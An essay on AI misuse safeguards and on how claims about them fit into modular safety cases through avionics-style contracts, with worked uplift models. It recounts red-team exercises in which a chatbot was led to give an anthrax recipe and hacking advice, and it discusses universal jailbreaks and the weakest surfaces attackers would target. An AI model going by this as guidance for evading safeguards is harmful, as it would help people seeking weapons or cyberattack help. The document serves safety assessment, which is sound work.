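# Misuse-safeguard effectiveness as a claim in modular AI safety cases

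## Misuse safeguards and the safety arguments that depend on them

Misuse safeguards are technical measures that AI developers use to try to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a system. They include training the model to decline certain requests, screening questions and answers with separate programs, and suspending accounts. Developers design the strictest safeguards for a few severe dangers, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

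A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format comes from older branches of engineering, such as avionics. When an AI developer uses a safety case to justify releasing a powerful model, one premise will often be that the misuse safeguards work. That premise can mean several things, and whether the decision to release is sound or reckless may depend on which is meant.

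### One request through four layers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a typical set of safeguards. If a user with no laboratory training asked this developer's commercial assistant to troubleshoot an experiment on a dangerous respiratory virus, the request would reach the safeguards in a fixed order.

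The first safeguard is an input classifier, a separate automated system that checks every request before the model answers, rejects harmful ones immediately and logs the incident. It can use only the user's side of the exchange. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may type the same sentence, so the developer has to choose how much legitimate work to block in order to catch more dangerous requests. In a July 2026 post on the cybersecurity classifiers of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a buffer that means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepts more false alarms as a result. SecurityWeek reported that in sensitive areas Fable 5 falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a block need not look like a refusal.

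If the classifier passes the virus question, the question reaches the model, where the next safeguard is refusal training. The developer has trained the model to decline requests that would help someone progress toward large-scale harm. Because the model has access to the conversation, it can respond to a purpose that emerges over several turns. But attackers can target this layer directly, because the model acts on the text they write.

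If the model answers, an output classifier examines the question and answer together and can block the answer before the user receives it. This catches dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, describes a version in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on biological or cyber topics and a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous enough to block. In Sol and Terra, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a warning pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has cleared it.

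Account-level enforcement draws on everything a user has tried over days or weeks, not just a single exchange. In Clymer and colleagues' example, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. OpenAI may also move an account to stricter blocking, or invite its owner to apply to a programme for vetted researchers. These measures usually come too late to take back an answer the user already has. OpenAI nevertheless expects frequent refusals and bans to gradually impede an aspiring bioweapon maker, who would need help many times, with troubleshooting at several stages. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement coarse because a defender's account can look much like an attacker's.

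Developers also have to maintain these layers. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists "maintenance safeguards" as a separate category. The hypothetical developer maintains its safeguards by paying outsiders who report weaknesses and by retraining its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks.

### Red teams and jailbreaks

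A jailbreak is a method of getting past safeguards, and a red team is a group that looks for jailbreaks on the defender's behalf. Developers pay or otherwise reward red teams to demonstrate safely that evasion is possible. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at the AI Security Institute working on a chatbot that at first declined to explain how to make anthrax but eventually gave a full recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team reports its findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses.

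A narrow jailbreak gets past the safeguards for one request or one small kind of task. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works for most harmful requests in a domain, so someone who has one can pursue a harmful project without finding a new jailbreak for each request.

There is no settled definition of a universal jailbreak. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues set a much higher bar, requiring a method that turns any question into one that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. A technique that works on four fifths of biology requests, with somewhat degraded answers, would therefore meet only FAR.AI's definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that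 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scale in place of a yes-or-no test. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, its score for scope runs from zero, for a trick that works on one specific action or target, to three, for a method that carries over to at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Readers can therefore learn little from a developer's report that testers found no universal jailbreak unless they know which definition the developer used.

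OpenAI is relatively unconcerned about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the effort rises steeply if the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues instead that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target a high-risk domain. Both positions seem defensible, and the choice between them depends on how many separate pieces of help the harm requires. OpenAI's reasoning is weaker where one good answer removes the attacker's main obstacle.

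### Claims, evidence and modules

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones, each narrow enough to test. A claim is a statement that the developer wants the reader to accept. Evidence is whatever the developer offers in support, such as a test result, a record of a procedure, or an expert's judgement.

In the example safety case of Clymer and colleagues, the top claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Several levels down, a supporting claim is that red team members are, on average, more competent than the novices they stand in for and have comparable money and motivation. As evidence, the developer can point out that it hired the testers for their record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, and gives them at least the resources and information a novice would have. A reviewer can dispute each of the many steps between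 the two claims. If the testers turn out to be amateurs on a flat fee, the top claim loses support, and the reviewer can identify exactly which step failed.

A module is a part of a safety case that one team can write and check by itself, and whose conclusion the rest of the case uses without repeating the work. The safeguard module argues how well misuse safeguards work, and a relying module is any part that takes that module's conclusion as a premise. For instance, an assessment of biological risk might combine a measurement of what the model can do, an estimate of who would try to abuse it, and the safeguard module's conclusion about how much resistance those people would meet. This division saves work, but the biologists who write the risk assessment may never learn that the safeguards team tested last month's classifier, or tested against attackers who gave up after an afternoon. Avionics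 engineers deal with this problem by writing a contract between modules, which records what one guarantees to the other and under which assumptions.

### How safeguards came to carry the argument

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) says a developer can show either that its system lacks dangerous capabilities or that the system is safe even with them. AI companies had taken the first route until about three months before publication. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all acknowledging that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

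Cybersecurity followed in March 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presented the company's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" cyber capability, the level below the top of OpenAI's scale. By July OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that, under their own frameworks, developers commit to additional safeguards once a model reaches a threshold at which it could enable serious harm without them.

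The argument for release then has roughly this shape:

1. Without safeguards, the model could give a novice serious help towards a catastrophe.
2. Some people would try to use it that way.
3. The safeguards stop or slow them enough to keep the added risk below an acceptable level.
4. So the developer may release the model.

A developer with a weaker model could argue that it is safe by denying only the first premise. Once a developer's own tests support that premise, its argument depends on denying the third, since nobody can sensibly deny the second. There are other options, such as strengthening society's defences until the model's help no longer makes much difference, but a developer about to launch a product cannot arrange that by itself.

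AI Lab Watch found that support for the third premise was uneven when the companies began to rely on it. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence of robustness, though not a full and valid safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI referred to "filters" without explaining what they were. AI Lab Watch also pointed out that the argument assumes no one steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. All four layers run on the developer's own servers, so a thief who copies the weights can easily switch the safeguards off. A safeguard module therefore needs a companion module on security, and AI Lab Watch considered the companies' security claims less credible than their safeguard claims.

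### One system, three measurements

Heron is a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice develop a biological weapon. Its developer can describe the safeguards using any of the following quantities.

The block rate is the share of a stated set of harmful attempts that safeguards stop. Testers send Heron 1,000 harmful requests that experts wrote in advance. The safeguards stop 990, so the block rate is 99% and the attack success rate is 1%.

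Time to universal jailbreak is the effort a specified kind of tester needs to find a universal jailbreak. Two experienced red teamers working together find one for Heron after 40 hours.

Residual uplift is the extra risk from deploying the safeguarded system. Analysts expect this kind of attack to cause $100 million of damage in an average year without Heron and $103 million with the safeguarded Heron on the market, so the residual uplift is $3 million a year.

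All of these figures can be true of Heron at once, and a reader can't work out the others from any one of them. At a 99% block rate, an attacker who needs a single answer and can make 100 independent tries has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. At the same block rate, an attacker who needs twenty different answers and gets one try at each has practically no chance of getting all twenty. Neither calculation applies to someone who has the 40-hour jailbreak, because most of their requests succeed and the 99% only describes attackers without it.

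The 40 hours are also hard to convert into risk. They measure the work of the first person to find the jailbreak, and if that person publishes it, the next user may need only minutes. Among attackers who have to start from nothing, a week's work would deter someone with a passing interest but may not deter someone whose project takes a year.

Residual uplift is the figure closest to what the person deciding on a release wants to know. It also depends the most on judgement, because somebody has to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation of it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A low value may not result from the safeguards. If people can freely get the same help from another company's model, Heron could add almost nothing to the world's risk even with its classifiers switched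 off.

### What the safeguard claim has to settle

No developer can promise that its safeguards will always hold. In its post on the redeployment of Fable 5, Anthropic suspects that no model provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and it expects that someone will eventually find universal ones. The safeguard module can therefore offer only a limited guarantee, and its authors must decide where the limits lie. They must also choose which of the three quantities to guarantee, which is difficult because the easiest one to measure bears least directly on the decision.

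A claim that safeguards are effective also has to specify which threat actors it covers. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers name the threat actors and assumptions alongside any requirement they set for their safeguards. The choice of actor matters a great deal, because a guarantee that safeguards stop a novice does not establish that they would stop a nation state. Clymer and colleagues consider a lone novice with less than $30,000, whereas OpenAI's cyber threat model extends to criminal operations and mid-tier nation states.

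Safeguards that hold up in testing before release may not hold up afterwards, when a large public that shares its discoveries replaces a handful of red teamers. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps testing throughout deployment and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month. They concede that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

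The last question is how much protection the layers provide together. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing them separately, to find specific weaknesses, and also together, because components that work correctly alone can create new vulnerabilities when combined. OpenAI keeps GPT-5.6's biological refusal training separate from its classifier training so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail on the same requests. If refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests and a classifier also misses 10%, the pair misses 1% when their failures are independent, but 10% when the same requests defeat both.

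## How avionics safety cases connect modules by contract

### Why engineers split the argument

Integrated Modular Avionics is a way of building aircraft electronics in which several functions share the same computers. Engineers can move a function to another computer, or add a new one, during the aircraft's life, but a traditional safety case covers only one complete system in one fixed configuration. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) proposes dividing the safety case into modules that follow the divisions in the hardware and software, so that engineers can replace one part of the argument and keep the rest. He also considers justifying every possible configuration in advance, which would cost far too much for all but small systems, and writing a new safety case for each change, which would lose the benefit of the flexible design.

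Avionics companies divide safety cases into modules largely to reduce the cost of recertifying changes. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a project by the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies with funding from the British Ministry of Defence. The companies found that the cost of recertifying any non-trivial change depended on the size and complexity of the whole system, and for many changes it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. They wanted it to depend on the size of the change. An engineer who alters the radio software may be confident that the safety argument for the brakes still holds, but without formal boundaries between the two, it is hard to justify leaving the brakes unexamined.

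The consortium tried the method on the mission computer of a military aircraft, writing a modular software safety case alongside the conventional one. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the modular approach is feasible for a system of that type. They don't report that it saved money on later changes, since the procedure for handling changes was still under development. Rushby, however, writes in *Compositional Certification* that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed assurance by components, because regulators deal with interactions by examining the whole system and the inside of every part. The American aviation regulator certified only airplanes, engines and propellers, though it had some weaker mechanisms for reusable software and modular avionics. The method gives AI developers a sensible way to organise an argument, but its use in aviation doesn't prove that regulators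 will accept it.

The combined effects of components need their own arguments in separate modules; Kelly does not claim that safe components alone make a safe system. Bate and Kelly (2003) add that the system's designers must have planned for properties such as independence, including that one element does not interfere with another.

### Public goals, away goals and contract modules

Engineers often draw these arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal, and a circle refers to a piece of evidence. Other shapes give the context, such as the operating conditions under which the claim holds. The *GSN Community Standard* (2021) is the current definition of the notation, and is maintained by the Assurance Case Working Group, a volunteer group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

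The modular extension of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) lets an argument in one module rest on a claim in another. A public goal is a claim that other modules can use. An away goal repeats that claim word for word in another module and names the module that contains its support. A biological risk assessment could thus include "Heron's safeguards resist novices" as an away goal and leave the supporting argument to the safeguards team.

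Away goals are "hard-wired", as Fenn and colleagues put it, so if the safeguards team rewrites its argument, the risk assessors have to edit theirs to point to the new version. A contract module avoids this by sitting between the two arguments. The risk assessment refers only to the contract, and the contract identifies the goal that provides the support. If the supporting argument changes, engineers update the contract and leave the risk assessment unchanged.

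Kelly originally proposed a table for each contract, listing the participating modules, the goals that match and the context that the participants agree is consistent. The avionics consortium found the table hard to use. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that the table had no place for the reasoning that connected one goal to another, which could be fairly complex. They replaced it with a small argument in the same notation as the rest of the case.

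Their worked example concerns applications that share a computer. The application module depends on the claim that the computer's architecture prevents undesired communication between applications. The architecture module has a public goal about partitioning (the separation of programs from one another) that appears to support this claim, but a context note lower in the module limits the argument to two partitions, p and q. Anyone who read only the public goal would think it covered every partition. Fenn and colleagues therefore require the contract to include such limits from the lower levels, along with any that the goal inherits from above.

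Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket to show how severe the effects can be when engineers reuse a component without exposing its assumptions. The same mistake is easy to make with AI safeguards. A public goal might state that classifiers stop biological misuse, while a note several levels down records that the testers used only the chat application.

To join two modules, Kelly has engineers compare the claims that one needs with the claims that the other supports, then check that their evidence and context are consistent, and finally confirm that every cross-referenced item exists. The consistency check is the hard part. For example, one module's evidence may assume that two components fail independently while a system model in the other shows a dependency between them. Fenn and colleagues found that contexts from independently developed modules almost never match directly, so they require only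 that the contexts can all be true at once and that the supporting claim still supports the other claim in that claim's context. They had no general method for showing this and left it for further work.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Computer scientists have a more exact version of the same idea. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) model a component through its contracts and formalise how components combine. The book-length *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) covers a general theory of contracts and the assume-guarantee form.

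An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). Both are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete history of what happens at the component's boundary. A contains the behaviours that the component's designer assumes of the surroundings, and G those that the designer guarantees. If M is the set of behaviours that the component can actually show, it satisfies the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

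In words, the guarantee G holds whenever the assumptions A hold. The contract places no requirements on the component outside A, so replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, which adds every behaviour outside A to the guarantee, does not change which components satisfy the contract. The rules below use this enlarged G because it makes them simpler.

A contract (A′, G′) refines another contract (A, G) when A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, meaning that the new contract assumes no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much. This is the formal condition for safely replacing a component, because anyone who could rely on the old component can then rely on the new one without reading its internal argument.

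When two components work together, their combined guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂, because both guarantees must hold. Their combined assumption is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). Each component may satisfy some of the other's assumptions, so their surroundings have to satisfy only the rest. In an example from Fenn and colleagues, software element A provides guarantee G1 if dependency D1 holds, and element B provides G2 if D2 and D3 hold. If G1 satisfies D2, the pair provides both guarantees as long as something else satisfies D1 and D3.

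An engineer who composes two contracts therefore has several things to check:

- Some possible surroundings satisfy the combined assumption. If none do, the components are incompatible.
- Some possible behaviour satisfies the combined guarantee. If none does, the two promises contradict each other.
- The combined contract refines the one that the larger system requires.

The last check is the one that matters most for a relying module, and two perfectly good contracts can fail it.

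Safeguard claims fit this theory imperfectly. A claim about a block rate or an average search time describes many attempts together, so no single history can satisfy or violate it. Misuse contracts can use the same form and checks, but a developer can't prove them the way an engineer might prove that a program never writes outside its own memory.

### A contract for Heron's safeguards

Recent work on AI safety cases draws on this engineering tradition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of frontier AI safety cases, cites Kelly's doctoral thesis and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims and arguments used in these cases. Its categories include constrained claims, which hold only within limits, and risk-based arguments, which link safety to formal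 risk. A safeguard module usually provides a constrained claim, and the module that uses this claim often contains a risk-based argument.

On the strength of the 40-hour red-team test, the safeguards team of the hypothetical assistant Heron might offer other modules the following contract.

| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| Attacker skill | Two people working together, no better at finding jailbreaks than the experienced red teamers in the test |
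| Attacker budget | Up to $5,000 of paid use of Heron |
| Attacker access | Up to ten ordinary accounts; no copy of the model's weights, no insider help and no jailbreak obtained from someone else |
| Product surfaces | The chat application and the public programming interface; not the version for vetted researchers |
| Model version | Heron 2.1 with the classifiers of 1 September |
| Harm domain | Biological weapons only |
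| Guaranteed quantity | Average search time of at least 13 hours to a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on more than three quarters of a fixed set of harmful requests |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence, from one test, if the chance of success is the same in every hour |
| Expiry conditions | 90 days after the test; any change to the model, classifiers or product surfaces; any credible report of a universal jailbreak |
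| Duty to notify | The safeguards team informs the owners of all relying modules within 24 hours of expiry and before any planned change |

The clauses on skill, budget, access, surfaces and domain are the assumptions (A), and the guaranteed quantity is the guarantee (G). The model version identifies the component. Expiry and notification are not part of the pair (A, G), but without them the relying team could go on using a contract that no longer describes the product.

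The guarantee is 13 hours, although the testers took 40, because one search is a small sample. Suppose the testers have the same chance of success in every hour. If the true average were 13.4 hours, a search would last 40 hours or longer about 5% of the time, since e^(−40/13.4) ≈ 0.05. A single result of 40 hours therefore only rules out averages below about 13 hours with 95% confidence. Some attackers could also succeed much sooner than the average. With an average of 13.4 hours, a pair with the testers' skill would have about a 14% chance of succeeding in the first two hours. The developer could raise the guaranteed figure by paying for more tests, without improving the safeguards.

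Developers can use refinement to identify which updates are safe to make without reopening the risk assessment. If new classifiers come with tests that support an average of 20 hours under the same assumptions, the new contract refines the old one, and the argument that relied on the old one still holds. If the update instead raises the figure to 30 hours on the chat application, more than double the original, but nobody has tested the programming interface, the new contract covers less than the old one. It therefore does not refine the old contract, and the risk assessors have to reopen their assessment.

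A developer may not want to publish every detail of its classifiers. The modular notation allows for this because a module can have more than one interface, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) mentions protecting intellectual property as a reason to limit what outsiders see. Under the 2021 standard, though, an interface that includes a goal must also include all the context related to that goal. So Heron's developer could keep its detection methods secret, but not the clause that excludes people who already have a jailbreak.

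### A contract that does not match

Heron's biological risk assessment contains the claim that, over the next year, novices who misuse Heron will add no more than $5 million to the expected damage from biological attacks. The claim needs support from the safeguard module, and the team writing the assessment finds the contract above.

Going through Kelly's steps shows that the risk assessment and the contract don't match, though both teams might believe they do because both documents say in some sense that the safeguards work. The risk assessment is about novices and needs a figure in dollars a year, while the contract is about experts and provides hours of searching. The risk assessment also covers twelve months, but the contract expires after 90 days at most. Finally, residual uplift compares a world with Heron to a world without it, and no red-team test of Heron makes that comparison.

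The contract also excludes anyone who obtains a jailbreak from someone else, and this exclusion matters most. Suppose 100 novices a year would try to use Heron for an attack, and unrestricted help from Heron would raise each one's chance of causing $1 billion of damage by a tenth of a percentage point. Without safeguards, the expected extra damage would be $100 million a year. With safeguards, it would be close to zero if none of the novices ever got a jailbreak. If an expert published one that worked for a month, the expected extra damage would be roughly $8 million, on the crude assumption that damage is proportional to the time the jailbreak works. If the developer closed it within a week, the damage would be about $2 million. The experts' average search time could be the same in all three cases, but the month-long jailbreak would exceed the $5 million limit.

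The evidence from the red-team test is still good, but the inference from it to the risk claim fails. The 2021 version of the notation lets a reviewer challenge any part of an argument, including by marking a supporting link as "defeated" while leaving the evidence intact. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that it is all too easy to attack valid evidence when the fault lies in how the argument uses it. In its account of the changes, the group relates the new marks to the criticisms of bias in safety cases made by Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

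Avionics offers a precedent for connecting claims to evidence that uses a different standard. Kelly describes a military safety case whose claims must use one standard's integrity levels, while the available software evidence uses a civil standard's assurance levels. He connects them with a "read-across" module, which breaks each level down into its individual requirements and contains an argument from one set to the other. He warns that real cases need longer chains of argument than his diagram shows.

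For Heron, the read-across module would have to establish at least the following:

1. Novices who search for a jailbreak themselves take at least as long as the experts did.
2. When somebody finds a jailbreak, it takes a known time to reach novices, and the developer can usually close it before they do much with it.
3. Novices cannot get enough help from narrow jailbreaks, or from requests that the safeguards simply miss.
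4. The number of novices who try, and the effort they are willing to make, stay within stated bounds.
5. A novice with a working jailbreak gains a limited amount over what other tools and sources already provide, and the resulting damage has an estimated cost.

The first claim is plausible and fairly easy to test. The second and third depend on how information spreads and how much separate help a weapon requires, and the developer would learn little about either from more hours of expert red teaming. The fourth and fifth require knowledge that a safeguards team probably doesn't have. An organisation could easily leave nobody responsible for the bridge, because the safeguards team assumes it is the biologists' job and the biologists assume it has already been built. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues attempt much of this work with a calculation that estimates residual uplift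 from red-team effort.

*Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* deals with a system that has a specification but lacks one component. In contract theory, the quotient is the least demanding specification for the missing component that still lets the whole system meet its own. The component's designer can assume whatever the system assumes and whatever the existing components guarantee. The component must then deliver the system's guarantee and satisfy the existing components' assumptions. In Heron, the bridge can assume the 13 hours, but it must reach the $5 million limit and deal with the safeguard contract's assumptions, including the one about borrowed jailbreaks. Those assumptions are easy to forget because they are written in another module.

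Heron's developer could avoid part of the problem by testing with novices, since it would no longer need to convert results from experts. But novices working alone in a test would still not represent novices who download an expert's method.

### Assumptions about people who want to break them

In an aircraft, engineers can usually make someone responsible for each assumption. If an application depends on separated memory, the operating system's supplier guarantees it, and the application's developers can ask for the evidence. Contract-based design often treats an assumption as a requirement on the component's surroundings. If the surroundings don't meet it, the designer changes either the component or the system around it. Heron's developer has no such choice, because it cannot avoid a world where some attackers are richer or more patient than its contract assumes.

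Other parts of the safety case can support some of the assumptions in Heron's contract. Identity checks can limit the number of accounts, and a security module can argue that nobody will steal the weights. The developer can connect both to its safeguard contract in the ordinary avionics way. But nobody can guarantee a limit on an attacker's skill, money or persistence. If an expert team spends $50,000, the contract remains logically true because it doesn't cover such a team, but that does not protect the public.

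The developer can only bound these assumptions and monitor them. To bound one, it sets the limit high enough that few attackers are likely to exceed it, and the relying module's risk estimate then includes those few as if the safeguards did not exist. In the example above, each novice with unrestricted help adds $1 million of expected damage. If two of the hundred novices had an expert working for them, the risk assessors would count $2 million for those two and have $3 million of their damage limit left for the other 98. The estimate of two might be badly wrong, but a reviewer can see and dispute it.

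Monitoring means looking for signs that an assumption has failed, such as a jailbreak for sale on a forum or a group of accounts that appear to belong to one person. Whoever finds such a sign then has a duty to notify the risk assessors. This works only for failures that leave traces. A capable attacker has a strong reason to keep a jailbreak private, so a month without any signs of failure is weak evidence that the contract still holds.

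Attackers also choose where to attack. Someone who finds that Heron's programming interface has weaker classifiers than its chat application will switch to the programming interface. The guarantee therefore has to hold on the weakest surface the contract covers, and an average over all surfaces would be misleading. Averaging failure rates over many flights can make sense for aircraft hardware because faults aren't directed at the least protected computer.

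Bate and Kelly make modular arguments conditional on an architecture designed for independence, which refusal training lacks. Refusal training changes the same weights that give Heron its knowledge of biology, so a new round can alter both what the model can do and what it declines to do. The developer then has to repeat the capability tests and the safeguard tests, however carefully it has separated the two modules on paper. Input and output classifiers are separate programs, so they come closer to the independence that avionics modules are designed for. The developer can replace one of them without measuring the underlying model's capabilities again.

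## Residual uplift in the 2025 example safety case for safeguards

Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, published in May 2025, contains a full version of the argument that Heron's risk assessors were missing. The danger in their example is that a novice uses the assistant to synthesise a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which announced the paper, explains that developers could make more transparent release decisions if they had thresholds for measured safeguard performance.

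The argument depends on safeguards delaying attackers, some of whom give up before they succeed. A developer that can measure the delay and estimate how long attackers will keep trying can calculate how many attacks its safeguards prevent.

### The Institute's five steps

The Institute had set out a general procedure three months earlier in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. It has five steps, and the example safety case can be read as one way of carrying them out:

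1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve. In the example, the assistant must not raise a class of risk above a threshold T when novices try to misuse it.
2. It lists its safeguards. Besides maintenance safeguards, the AI Security Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which restrict what a user can get from the assistant, from access safeguards, which keep attackers from using it at all.
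3. It gathers evidence that they work, in this case mainly from red teaming.
4. It plans regular reassessment. The developer in the example keeps testing for as long as the assistant is available.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Clymer and colleagues place the safety case itself here.

In its summary of the last step, the Institute asks for a justification but gives no method for calculating one. The example safety case provides a method, called an uplift model.

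### Measuring the cost of evasion

The test begins with a set of harmful requests that a novice would need to make. The set should cover each stage of the project in realistic proportions, but it need not cover every possible route to the pathogen. The developer hides the requests from the people who build the safeguards so that they can't tune them to the test. If the real questions are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use safer ones but has to justify the substitution.

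Contractors and members of the public try to get the requests answered. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus, while members of the public earn money only for success. The developer drops contractors who fall far behind the rest, since bored testers would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Testers may rephrase a request, split it into parts or use a jailbreak they found online. They can submit an answer once every five minutes, and a grader scores it from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the unsafeguarded assistant would have provided. Once the score is high enough, they move on to another request. They may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers in the order the work requires, so this rule is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

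The result is an evasion-cost curve, which gives the total time testers need to get any number of requests answered. If every request needs its own four-hour jailbreak, the curve is a straight line and 100 answers take 400 hours. If a tester spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and five minutes on each request after that, 100 answers take about 48 hours. A block rate cannot distinguish these cases, and the time to the first universal jailbreak covers only the first 40 hours of the second.

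The developer's daily retraining on new attacks complicates the measurement. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get answers to all the test requests in an afternoon, while a real novice would get through only a few questions before the next update because they spend the rest of the day on other work. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can also make variants of each one and give them to several testers, which provides more chances to observe how well patching works.

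Account bans need a separate test, in which a red team tries to keep using the assistant despite being banned. The developer adds the resulting delay to the main curve. If a novice suffers five bans and needs three days to replace each account, bans add 15 days. But a lawful red team can't buy stolen identity documents, and someone who can might replace an account in an hour. The developer has to ask experts to adjust for such illegal methods, which makes the ban figure less reliable than the rest of the curve. Including an unreliable figure is still better than ignoring bans. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and do not cover access controls and monitoring after release.

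### The uplift model

The model compares three situations: no assistant (A_none), the assistant without safeguards (A_pre) and the assistant with them (A_post). It needs these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Threat experts |
| T, with density f_T(t) | Time an attacker is willing to invest (here T is a time, not the risk threshold) | Threat experts |
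| p_none(t) | Chance of success after investing time t without the assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r), with density f_(E,r) | Total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | The red-team test |

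Residual uplift is the difference between two risks:

U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

Each risk is an expected amount of damage per year:

R(A_none) = aD ∫₀^∞ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(A_post) = aD ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral averages an attacker's chance of success over every length of time they might invest, weighting each length by the probability that an attacker invests that much. Multiplying this average by a and D gives yearly damage.

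Clymer and colleagues' printed formula for R(A_none) has p_pre in place of p_none. This looks like a slip, since they define p_none as the chance of success when no assistant exists. With p_pre, U would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unsafeguarded one. Because safeguards only add time, U could never be above zero, and every deployment would pass.

The red-team result enters through one more equation:

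p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days and give the attacker some chance of success. Safeguards add E(r) days of evasion before the attacker reaches the same chance, so the equation shifts the success curve to the right by E(r) days.

### A worked example

In a simple example, attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share who persist for at least t days is e^(−t/60). If all of them persisted long enough, one attempt a year would succeed. Success takes 200 days without AI and 60 days with the unsafeguarded assistant. An attacker who makes three requests a day makes 180 requests in those 60 days, and the red team finds that evading safeguards for 180 requests takes 90 days. Success with safeguards therefore takes 60 + 90 = 150 days.

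Expected successes per year are then:

- without AI, e^(−200/60) ≈ 0.036;
- with the unsafeguarded assistant, e^(−60/60) ≈ 0.368;
- with the safeguarded assistant, e^(−150/60) ≈ 0.082.

The unsafeguarded assistant adds 0.332 expected successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.046, so the safeguards remove about 86% of the uplift. If somebody releases a universal jailbreak that cuts the evasion time from 90 days to 5, success takes 65 days and expected successes rise to 0.338 a year. The uplift is then 0.303, about 91% of the uplift without safeguards.

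The result is sensitive to patience, which no red team can measure:

| Mean persistence | Successes without AI | Unsafeguarded | Safeguarded | Uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.001 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 96% |
| 60 days | 0.036 | 0.368 | 0.082 | 86% |
| 120 days | 0.189 | 0.607 | 0.287 | 77% |

The residual uplift varies much more than the percentages, which look fairly stable. It is about 0.005 successes a year if attackers last 30 days on average and 0.098 if they last 120, nearly eighteen times as many.

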